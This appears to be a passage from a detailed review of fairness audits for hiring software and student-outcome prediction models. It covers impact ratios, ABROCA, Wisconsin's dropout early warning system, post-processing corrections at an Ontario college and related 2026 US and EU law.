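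Grouping positions by occupation did not solve the problem in the pymetrics data. Ratios by occupation stayed above 0.8 except for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that the US guidelines apply to each job, because they are meant to show whether a particular employer discriminates. New York's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor historical data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of it. An audit could therefore follow the city's instructions and report 0.91 for the two jobs above.

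Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data on Black applicants to be tested separately. This is a reason for vendors to publish pooled figures alongside the results for positions with more applicants, but a poor reason to publish only pooled figures.

### Rejection by every employer

A vendor shared by several employers can also harm candidates in a way that no group metric would detect. Most pymetrics games were the same for every employer, and the company reused a candidate's results for 330 days. A candidate whose results suited few employers' models could be rejected repeatedly, whatever their race or sex.

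The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If four employers each rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would get no recommendation. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% actually got none. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the 4% figure for people who applied to ten positions. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so that figure represents about 21 people.

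The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce, so repeated rejection is not inevitable in hiring. The comparison with hiring software is rough, because the jobs were all entry-level and the experiment measured callbacks from employers rather than recommendations from software.

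To test whether the rejected candidates were simply weak, the team had pymetrics run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models and got results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models. But under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, a candidate would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

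These results come from one vendor, whose game-based tests may differ from software that reads CVs. The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were and did not see whom the employers hired.

### Barcelona's employment service

In New York, the bias audit looks only at the software. Galdón-Clavell instead followed candidates through a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, using about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The process has seven stages:

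1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The service assigns it to a member of staff, called an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not significant and corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists showed a different pattern when the audit separated them by type of job.

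| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

For vacancies paying under €15,000, the ratio was 1.01. The gap therefore appeared in the better-paid and full-time jobs. Women's matches also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. Differences between industries don't fully explain this, since women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and significantly less in 12.

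The ratio of 0.786 has a p-value below 0.001, which establishes that the rates for women and men differ but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell herself advises caution with results so close to that threshold. The more important finding is how much the ratio changes with salary and working hours.

Some of the other results are weaker. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295, but this was based on only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist. The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have failed to reach older people or screened them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

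The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches and ranks candidates, how much weight it gives each factor, or whether it had tested for bias, and Barcelona Activa did not know either. Colleges that buy software to predict student outcomes face the same obstacle. Nobody recorded when analysts used TalentClue's sex and age filters, which keywords they chose, or why they left someone off a shortlist.

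The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and a quarter of the records did not list gender. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose the matches. But differences in experience might explain part of it, and without that information nobody can compare women with similarly qualified men.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded change to the software. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, so part of the narrowing may reflect the lower rate for everyone. Audits of the same system in those two years would have produced very different results.

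Galdón-Clavell concludes that employers need continuous monitoring, with support from independent evaluation providers. She works for Eticas, which sells audits and stands to gain from this advice, though the EU funded the work. The change over time supports her case for monitoring. Her comparison with New York is less convincing. She says an audit under Local Law 144 would have cleared the system because overall hiring was equal. But the city's audits measure whom a tool selects or scores highly, which is closer to the shortlist than to the final hire.

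### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Providers of this software must manage risks, allow for human oversight and examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 72 also requires them to monitor their systems after sale. That duty can be hard to meet in cases like Barcelona's, where the records of who was searched for and shortlisted belong to the customer. European law forbids indirect discrimination but has no equivalent of the 0.8 threshold.

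These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed them. Galdón-Clavell gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act does not require vendors of hiring models to meet these duties.

Colorado, California and Illinois also have rules on automated decisions. Galdón-Clavell groups these rules with New York's because they generally rely on assessments before use, at intervals or after particular events. Such assessments could miss a disparity that arises between one assessment and the next.

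The federal government has moved the other way. Disparate-impact liability lets people challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer did not intend it to. President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14281 set out to end the use of this liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

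On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion finding the EEOC's reading of the law unconstitutional, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. People who challenge the practice must prove that it directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that works equally well with smaller gaps.

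The concern about pressure has some basis, because an employer can quickly raise a low ratio by using a different cut-off for each race, which Congress banned for employment tests in 1991. But an employer can also drop a game or question that does not predict performance, which treats nobody differently because of race. A test of intent would miss the disparities in the pymetrics results, since the games did not openly contain information about race and the company was trying to avoid those disparities.

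The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring note that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* adds that individuals can still sue. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) reports that in one such case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has given preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to claim that screening software discriminated by age.

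The EEOC may soon rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision to do so in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal has gone to the White House for review, but no final rule had appeared at the time of the National Law Review's report. Other agencies could still apply the guidelines, and New York's law would still require impact ratios.

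Evidence may also become harder to get. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers summarise their workers' race and sex. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to collect more than these reports, including vendor records that would show repeated rejection across employers.

The demand for a better alternative would be especially hard to meet in a case about an algorithm. A fairness toolkit can help find one by training many models and comparing their accuracy and selection rates, but this requires the training data. Bommasani and colleagues had 4.2 million recommendations, but they could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps because they had not seen how it developed the models it sold. A rejected applicant would start with much less information and would probably need a court order to get the vendor's records.

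## Audits of models that predict student outcomes

Schools and colleges use models to predict which students will drop out, what grades they will get, what score a human marker would give an essay, and whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. Dropout predictions usually feed an early warning system, which scores students' risk so that staff can offer support. Tutoring software uses next-answer predictions to decide when a pupil has mastered a skill and can move on. Unlike employers, schools usually learn the outcome for everyone they scored, so auditors can compare error rates as well as selection rates.

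An auditor has to know what staff do when a model flags a student before deciding which error rate matters. If flagged students get a tutor, a false alarm costs the school some money, and the serious error is missing a student who needed the tutor. If a flag makes teachers expect less of a student, a false alarm is the serious error because it can harm the student. In Racine, Wisconsin, middle schools once used dropout scores to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The EU's AI Act treats some educational software as high-risk.

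### The area between two ROC curves

Education researchers often compare groups across all thresholds, using each group's ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 2019 Gardner, Brooks and Baker proposed a measure of the distance between two groups' curves, called ABROCA (absolute between-ROC area):

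ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here ROC_A(x) is group A's true positive rate at the threshold where its false positive rate is x.

In the scholarship example, each group's ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the group's measured rates. The AUC is 0.80 for group A and 0.775 for group B, a difference of 0.025. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.177. To the left of that point, group B's curve is higher, and the area between the curves is 0.009. To the right, group A's curve is higher, and the area is 0.034. The difference in AUC is the second area minus the first, while ABROCA is their sum, 0.043.

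Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's can completely hide a large gap. If group B had a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.70, both groups would have an AUC of 0.80, but ABROCA would be 0.055. At a false positive rate of 0.10, the model would identify 70% of group B's completers and only 40% of group A's.

ABROCA does not detect a uniform shift in one group's scores. If a vendor subtracted 0.1 from every score in group B, the order of scores within the group would stay the same, and so would its ROC curve. ABROCA would not change, although fewer people in group B would pass a common threshold.

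ABROCA also exaggerates differences in small samples. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, random differences between the ROC curves add up instead of cancelling. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups of the same size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The scholarship fund's 0.043, from 1,000 applicants, is therefore not much more than chance might produce. The simulated values were even higher when one group or one outcome was rare, as dropout often is.

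A permutation test can allow for this. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, compares the real ABROCA with values calculated after shuffling the group labels, as FairLogue does with error gaps. With 1,000 people in the test set, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. With 2,000 people, it still usually missed differences of 0.05 or less, and it performed poorly even on larger differences if 90% of people belonged to one group or had the same outcome. A finding of "no significant bias" in a typical education study is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. The simulations left out curves that truly cross, the cases ABROCA was meant for, so it is less clear how well the test detects them.

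### Predicting a pupil's next answer

Knowledge tracing models use a pupil's past answers to predict whether the next one will be right. Earlier fairness studies mostly examined an older statistical version. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four neural networks: DKT, which processes answers in sequence; DKVMN, which adds an external memory; and SAKT and AKT, which use attention to weigh past answers. AKT also learns how difficult each question is.

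The team trained the models on two public datasets. Eedi has 15.9 million answers to multiple-choice maths questions from 118,971 pupils, and OULAD has 166,875 assessment submissions from 19,822 students at the Open University in Britain. For each ABROCA value, the team calculated a bootstrap interval by resampling by student and ran a permutation test with 200 shuffles. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 44 tests of the unmitigated models.

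The table shows the Eedi results. Eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, a related school subsidy, stands in for poverty.

| Model | AUC | ABROCA, free school meals | ABROCA, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| AKT without question difficulty | 0.766 | 0.018 | 0.003 |

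All four models predicted poorer pupils' answers less well, and the difference was statistically significant. On OULAD, by contrast, the deprivation of a student's neighbourhood made no measurable difference, but ABROCA for gender was 0.015 to 0.019 and was significant for three of the four models after correction.

A gap of 0.02 is small. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, AKT scores the right one higher about 81% of the time, and about two percentage points less often for poorer pupils than for others. An audit with 1,000 test cases could not have distinguished this gap from chance. Dang and colleagues accept that the gaps are small in absolute terms and do not claim that the gaps harm pupils. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, the groups' true or false positive rates differed by about nine percentage points. Tutoring software that moved pupils on at that threshold would treat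 the groups more differently than ABROCA suggests.

The average also hides variation between topics. On the worst of 195 maths skills, AKT's ABROCA was 0.122. Up to 39 skills showed a significant gap, though this count is probably too high because the test shuffled answers individually instead of keeping each pupil's answers together.

Dang and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, AKT, was also the most biased, and that both the extra accuracy and the extra bias disappeared when they removed question difficulty. They suggest going back to an older architecture as one response to a failed audit. But AKT's AUC was four to five points higher than the other models', while its gap between poorer pupils and others was only half a point wider, so poorer pupils almost certainly got better predictions too, and going back would be another case of levelling down.

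Reweighing and adversarial training changed ABROCA by at most 0.0015 in every case but one. In that case, AKT's ABROCA for gender on OULAD fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but its AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711. The small changes are not very surprising. Reweighing balances base rates, and this adversary was trained to remove information about the group, but neither method is designed to make the model rank answers equally well in both groups.

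The choice of label mattered more. OULAD records marks out of 100, and Dang and colleagues counted 70 or more as correct. When they used 60 instead, the gender gap was not significant for any model. At 40, the official pass mark, the gap roughly doubled and was nominally significant for all four. Missing records limit the Eedi results as well, because the dataset has no information on free school meals for 71% of pupils.

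### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 inputs, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race. The software added a margin of about 0.03 to the estimate and labelled a pupil high risk if the result was still below 0.785.

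*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with their actual outcomes.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | under 70% |

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the system sorted pupils accurately by risk, with an AUC of 0.80. The Markup, an American news organisation, concluded that it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. Both conclusions describe much the same facts. Most high-risk pupils graduated on time, but they were about ten times as likely as low-risk pupils not to. The high-risk label did not mean that a pupil would probably fail to graduate on time, although a red mark beside a name could easily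 give teachers that impression. Some apparent false alarms may also be successes, since a flagged pupil who graduates because of extra help is counted as an error.

The Markup also found that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that, at any given score, non-White pupils were less likely to graduate than White pupils, so the scores understated their relative risk. Both findings can be true, despite appearing to conflict, if The Markup compared only pupils who graduated. The figures below are invented, but their graduation rates are close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20.

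| | White pupils (1,000) | Black pupils (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 350 |
| Flagged, but graduated | 45 | 210 |
| False alarms among graduates | 5% | 28% |
| False alarms among flagged pupils | 75% | 60% |

Black pupils who go on to graduate are far more likely to have been flagged, even though flags are correct more often for Black pupils. These two measures conflict as they did for COMPAS, but here each corresponds to a different harm. If the label carries a stigma, it harms graduates who were flagged. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated in Kenosha in 2022, told The Markup that the label makes students of colour feel "like they automatically have less".

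If the label brings help, pupils who are passed over are harmed. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach the White pupils first. ABROCA could not detect this disparity, because it does not change when all of a group's scores shift together.

The department rejected The Markup's criticism. A spokesperson said the analysis was "math that reflects our systems" and that the reporters misunderstood how it worked.

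### Whether the scores helped anyone graduate

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction changes nothing until someone acts on it. Fair predictions therefore do not guarantee fair benefits. Suppose a model flags 70% of struggling pupils in each of two groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. If tutoring helps one in five flagged pupils in the first group, but only one in twenty in the second because their schools have few tutors, the system helps 14 of every 100 struggling pupils in the first group and 3.5 in the second. No metric calculated from predictions and labels would show this difference.

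Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate the benefit in Wisconsin. Pupils just either side of the threshold are nearly identical, but only those below it get the high-risk label, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold is probably an effect of the label. They found a jump of 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The Markup had reported from an unpublished draft that the system had no effect on high-risk pupils. The later paper concludes only that the label may have helped, and that the data are also consistent with no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the threshold, and it compares a high-risk label with a moderate one, not with having no system.

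Perdomo and colleagues cite a federal trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

Nobody can tell which kinds of help worked in Wisconsin. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores, and no one systematically recorded what the schools did. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup.

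Simulation cannot show whether support reduces dropout. In *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) built a tool that simulates how dropout would change if support lowered a student's weekly risk by a chosen amount. They state that the simulated improvement follows from this assumption and is not evidence that support works.

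Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, both models lead to the same number of extra graduates. Much of the argument depends on that assumption. In a cohort of 40,000, the individual model would reach about 300 more pupils who were not going to graduate on time. If help works best for those pupils, individual scores are worth having. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools.

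Still, five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts, so sending money to schools is a serious alternative. In 2011 the department asked for $20 million for struggling districts, but the governor cut school funding instead, and the department turned to prediction. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a former Milwaukee pupil similarly argued that the state should use the data to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

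The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction says on its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page that DEWS scores have been unavailable since 12 October 2023 while it evaluates the system's future.

### Missing values and fragile datasets

Student records are often incomplete, so an analyst must either drop the incomplete ones or estimate the missing values (imputation). Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, compared the two approaches on a national American survey, predicting which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. Imputation made predictions more accurate but widened the measured gaps for Black and Hispanic students. It made little difference whether the team replaced missing values with the average, values from similar students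 or several estimates combined.

They describe this as imputation introducing bias. Their own counts suggest another explanation. These percentages come from one random split of the data.

| Test group | Incomplete records dropped | Missing values filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Black students | 19 | 114 |
| White students | 175 | 727 |
| Black students who earned a degree | 68% | 54% |
| White students who earned a degree | 73% | 72% |
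| Black students predicted to earn one | 79% | 68% |
| White students predicted to earn one | 83% | 82% |

Dropping incomplete records removed more than three-quarters of the students, including a larger share of Black students than of White ones. The Black students who remained were unusually successful, so the actual gap in degree attainment shrank from 18 points to 5, and the predicted gap shrank too. Much of the bias that imputation appeared to add was probably already present among the students removed when incomplete records were dropped. Without those records, the test group had only six Black students without a degree, far too few to measure a false positive rate for Black students.

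A dataset can also be too weak to support any audit. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applied four checks to seven public datasets: whether a simple model beats guessing the average, whether it does so reliably across 100 random splits, whether it does better than with shuffled labels, and whether it still works on a school or course it has not seen. Only three datasets passed all four checks.

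Most failures were on the last check. On a dataset of Portuguese grades from two schools, the model explained 24% of the variation in grades when its training data included pupils from both schools. When it was trained on one school and tested on the other, it did worse than guessing the average grade. Ma and Zhang did not compare demographic groups, but a model's fairness can also fail to carry over to new settings, as it did when researchers applied income models trained in one state to another. OULAD, which Dang and colleagues used, was one of the three datasets that passed.

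### When the label is a marker's judgement

Unlike graduation, an essay score is a matter of opinion. Kizilcec and Lee explain that automated scoring systems predict the score a human marker would give. Suppose markers give essays by second-language writers half a point less than equally good essays by native speakers, on a scale of one to six. A model that copies the markers perfectly has no error in either group, so a toolkit would report no bias. If a better model's scores did not depend on the writer's background, they would be half a point higher than the markers' scores for second-language writers, and the toolkit would report a gap.

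To detect this, an auditor needs a second set of scores from markers who agree on what good writing is and don't know who wrote each essay. This doesn't work if the disagreement is about whether unusual grammar should lose marks at all. If a language model marks the essays, the auditor can also change details such as the writer's name and check whether the score changes, as in the name-swap test for summaries.

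Using a language model to produce labels creates another problem. One of Ma and Zhang's seven datasets contains 186 lecture segments scored by a GPT model. It failed all four checks, and the simple model beat shuffled labels in only 23% of the splits tested. Ma and Zhang warn that when the inputs and labels come from the same automated process, a model may appear to predict teaching quality when it has only learned the quirks of that process. The dataset is small and concerns lectures, so it does not show how well language models mark essays.

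### The structural critique

*Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) argues that comparing a model's performance between groups is the wrong way to judge educational AI, because a model can perform equally well for all groups and still reinforce an unjust school system. The paper cites the history of testing, in which specialists spent decades checking whether questions on exams such as the SAT were equally difficult for students of equal ability in different groups, but rarely asked who had defined "ability" or whether students wanted anyone to predict it. Audits also require schools to collect more data about groups that surveillance has often harmed.

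They criticise Kizilcec and Lee in particular for assuming that a new technology is generally beneficial and that the remaining task is to share its benefits fairly. The Wisconsin case supports this objection. There is no firm evidence that the scores helped, and correcting them so that pupils at equal risk ranked equally would not have provided any tutors.

Kizilcec and Lee address injustice outside the model. They warn against treating the status quo as fixed, and note that most studies of educational technology find that the technology widens existing gaps between students. Finding this requires comparing groups. The case for sending money to Wisconsin's worst-off schools also depends on measurement, because Perdomo and colleagues needed ten years of scores and outcomes to show how little the individual predictions added.

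Refusing to measure whether the predictions were fair would also have protected the department. According to The Markup, the department's own unpublished research showed in 2021 that they were unfair, but schools kept receiving them for two more years. Pupils never saw the comparison, so they could not object to it.

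## Correcting a vendor's early warning system at a college

Wisconsin's education department ran its own dropout model, but many colleges buy theirs and may see only the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked what such colleges can do about unequal errors. They tested six post-processing methods on student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

### The records and the stand-in model

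The records cover 168,550 first-semester students, 97,599 of them domestic and 70,951 international. The model uses 46 inputs, all known at enrolment, including school grades, programme, age and gender. The label is whether a student completed the programme in the time allowed. Students who failed, withdrew or transferred elsewhere count as unsuccessful.

The researchers could not experiment on the college's live system, so they built a replica of the same general type, an ensemble of decision trees. They used half the records to train it, a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up the corrections, and the last quarter (42,138 students) as a test set. From then on they treated the replica as a vendor's product that they could not inspect or retrain.

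In this study, a positive prediction means the model expects a student to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no adviser sees. A false negative is a successful student who gets flagged, which takes up an adviser's time and may stigmatize the student. The table shows both errors in the test set before any fairness correction. "Struggling" means the student did not complete on time. The completion rates are calculated from the published error rates.

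| Group (students tested) | Completed | Flagged | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic (24,400) | 66% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| International (17,738) | 84% | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| Women (20,830) | 78% | 12% | 56% | 3% |
| Men (21,266) | 69% | 23% | 41% | 7% |
| Unknown gender (42) | 43% | 55% | 29% | 33% |

Overall, the replica missed about 5,200 of roughly 11,100 struggling students, or 47%.

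Some of the gap between domestic and international students came from calibration, a step most developers would consider routine. Before calibration, the replica missed 37% of struggling domestic students and 41% of struggling international ones. Calibration widened that gap from 4 to 12.5 percentage points, which McConvey and colleagues call a slight increase. Four of the six fairness methods changed the gap by less than calibration did.

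### What the six methods did

The team ran each method separately for age, gender and residency (domestic or international).

- GetFair looks for a single cut-off that balances accuracy against equal rates of predicted success. It narrowed the residency gap in predicted success from 16 points to 12, but missed 50% of struggling domestic students instead of 44%.
- Decoupled classifiers convert the scores into new probabilities with a separate formula for each group. The scores were already calibrated, so this changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency.
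- Reject option classification, which reverses borderline decisions according to group, widened the residency gap in predicted success to 21 points.
- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses the predictions that it estimates contribute most to a gap. It almost eliminated the TPR gap between women and men, but missed 84% of struggling women and 73% of struggling men.
- Bias mitigation post-processing looks for people whose prediction would change if they belonged to another group. It changed 706 predictions for residency, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students it missed rose from 56% to 77%.
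- Group-balanced conformal prediction gives each group its own cut-off so that the same share of each is predicted to succeed. With a target of 50%, the actual shares ranged from 44% to 50% in the main groups, but TPRs fell by 0.29 to 0.48 and about half of all students were flagged.

A seventh method, xOrder, proved unusable. It handles only two groups, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing.

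McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. MBS is their clearest example. When correcting for gender, it changed 4,842 predictions, and the error rates imply that about 3,400 of these changes took a struggling student off the advisers' lists. An administrator who saw only the TPR gap would think the system had improved.

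Two details make the MBS test weaker evidence against the method. The researchers had set a limit of 0.05 on TPR gaps, and the gap between women and men was already within it, at 0.035. The group that broke the limit was almost certainly the students of unknown gender, whose TPR was 0.667. The method apparently reclassified thousands of women and men to correct a gap involving a few dozen students.

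The team's version also estimated each student's group from the score alone, so it had to treat two students with the same score identically. In practice, it predicted success more readily for everyone. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a related method that estimates group membership from a person's other features, which gives it more information about whose prediction to change.

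### Choosing the disadvantaged group by its size

Reject option classification and bias mitigation post-processing both take the disadvantaged group as an input. In the Ontario versions, the software used the smallest group. For residency, that was international students, whose predicted success was already higher, so both corrections widened the gap.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, favouring domestic students, the group with the lowest predicted success. Bias mitigation post-processing changed no predictions, while the reject option changed 1,579. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published rates.

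| Reject option | No correction | Smallest group favoured | Group with lowest predicted success favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic students predicted to succeed | 75.6% | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| International students predicted to succeed | 91.6% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Struggling domestic students missed | 43.8% | 38.4% | 49.9% |
| Struggling international students missed | 56.3% | 58.2% | 46.2% |
| All struggling students missed | 5,200 | 4,800 | 5,400 |
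| All students flagged | 7,400 | 8,400 | 7,100 |

The second run was a success by the usual fairness metrics. The gap in predicted success fell from 16 points to under 9, and the TPR gap fell from 6 points to 1. The gap in missed students fell from 12.5 points to under 4, with domestic students now worse off. But the system missed about 200 more struggling students than with no correction. The supposedly misdirected version missed about 400 fewer, because it flagged about 1,000 more students.

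The researchers treated a prediction of success as the favourable decision, but if a flag brings help, a struggling student is better off being flagged. By that standard, international students were the disadvantaged group from the start, because the replica missed more of those who struggled. McConvey and colleagues accept that neither a group's size nor its predicted success shows whether it is disadvantaged.

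They attribute the failure partly to procurement, arguing that a college without access to the model cannot detect or override such a bad assumption. This argument is unconvincing, because the college would be applying the correction itself. It has the scores, the groups and past outcomes, so it could compare the results before and after the correction, as the researchers did.

### Students of unknown gender

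The college's data has one category for non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records. This category has 154 people in the full dataset and 42 in the test set, 18 of whom completed on time. The replica correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, a TPR of 0.667 with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.88. GetFair and two other methods raised the TPR to 0.722 by correctly predicting success for one more student.

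McConvey and colleagues conclude that no method served this group well, but the results were mixed. Successful students in the group were far more likely to be flagged than successful women or men. However, the replica missed only 7 of the 24 who struggled, a smaller share than for women or men, and the researchers consider missing a struggling student the more serious error. Because the group has only 42 students, a college would learn more by reading their files than by adjusting a cut-off.

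### How many students advisers can see

McConvey and colleagues reject group-balanced conformal prediction mainly because no college could act on so many flags. In their illustration, a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers would have to give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. At the replica's original flag rate of 18%, each would have about 35. The method did find most of the struggling students, missing only 16% of the domestic ones and 9% of the international ones.

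The researchers put realistic capacity at 8% to 25% of students. This range matches the replica's flag rates for international and domestic students, and is not a count of how many students advisers could see. The researchers also chose the 50% target. With a target of 82%, the same method would have flagged about 18% of every group and left the total caseload unchanged.

A college can instead start with the number of places. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) calculate one cut-off that gives the preferred balance of errors and fairness and another that fills the available places, then use the stricter of the two. The number of places decided the cut-off in over 80% of the configurations they tested, and in those cases giving fairness more weight had no effect on who got help. They apply the same cut-off to everyone because American law restricts group-specific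 cut-offs in employment and credit.

Where separate cut-offs for each group are lawful, a college may be able to make its list fairer without adding places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes with limited places, including one for the 10,000 students judged most likely to drop out in the state of San Salvador, El Salvador. They chose the cut-offs so that each programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group, without changing the total number of places. When they tested the cut-offs on later data, the gaps between groups in that share shrank substantially, and the proportion of selected cases that were in need changed by no more than one percentage point.

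*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) suggests why this reduces accuracy so little. When far more people need help than a programme can take, many lists of whom to help are about equally accurate, so staff can swap some high-risk people in one group for people at similar risk in another. The Ontario replica flagged 18% of students while about 26% did not complete, so there may be some room for such swaps. McConvey and colleagues did not test this approach, which is the most important gap in their comparison.

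### How far the results depend on the replica and the adaptations

The error rates come from the replica, and an earlier replica of the same college's system gave different ones. *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (McConvey, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier replica, which was built from 102,353 records from 2011 to 2019. Both replicas missed struggling women more often than struggling men, and older students more often than younger ones, but their results differed on residency. The earlier replica missed 32% of struggling domestic women and 26% of struggling international women, with a similar pattern for men. A college that relied on the later replica could therefore correct its live system in the wrong direction.

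The two studies also convert scores into flags differently. The later one flags students whose chance of success is below about 50%. McConvey, Das and colleagues report that the live system labels the lowest 23% of scores high risk and the next 27% medium risk, whatever the probabilities are. With a fixed quota, a correction that takes one student off the high-risk list must add another. The later study therefore shows how its versions of the methods behave with a fixed cut-off, but not how they would change the lists that advisers at this college receive.

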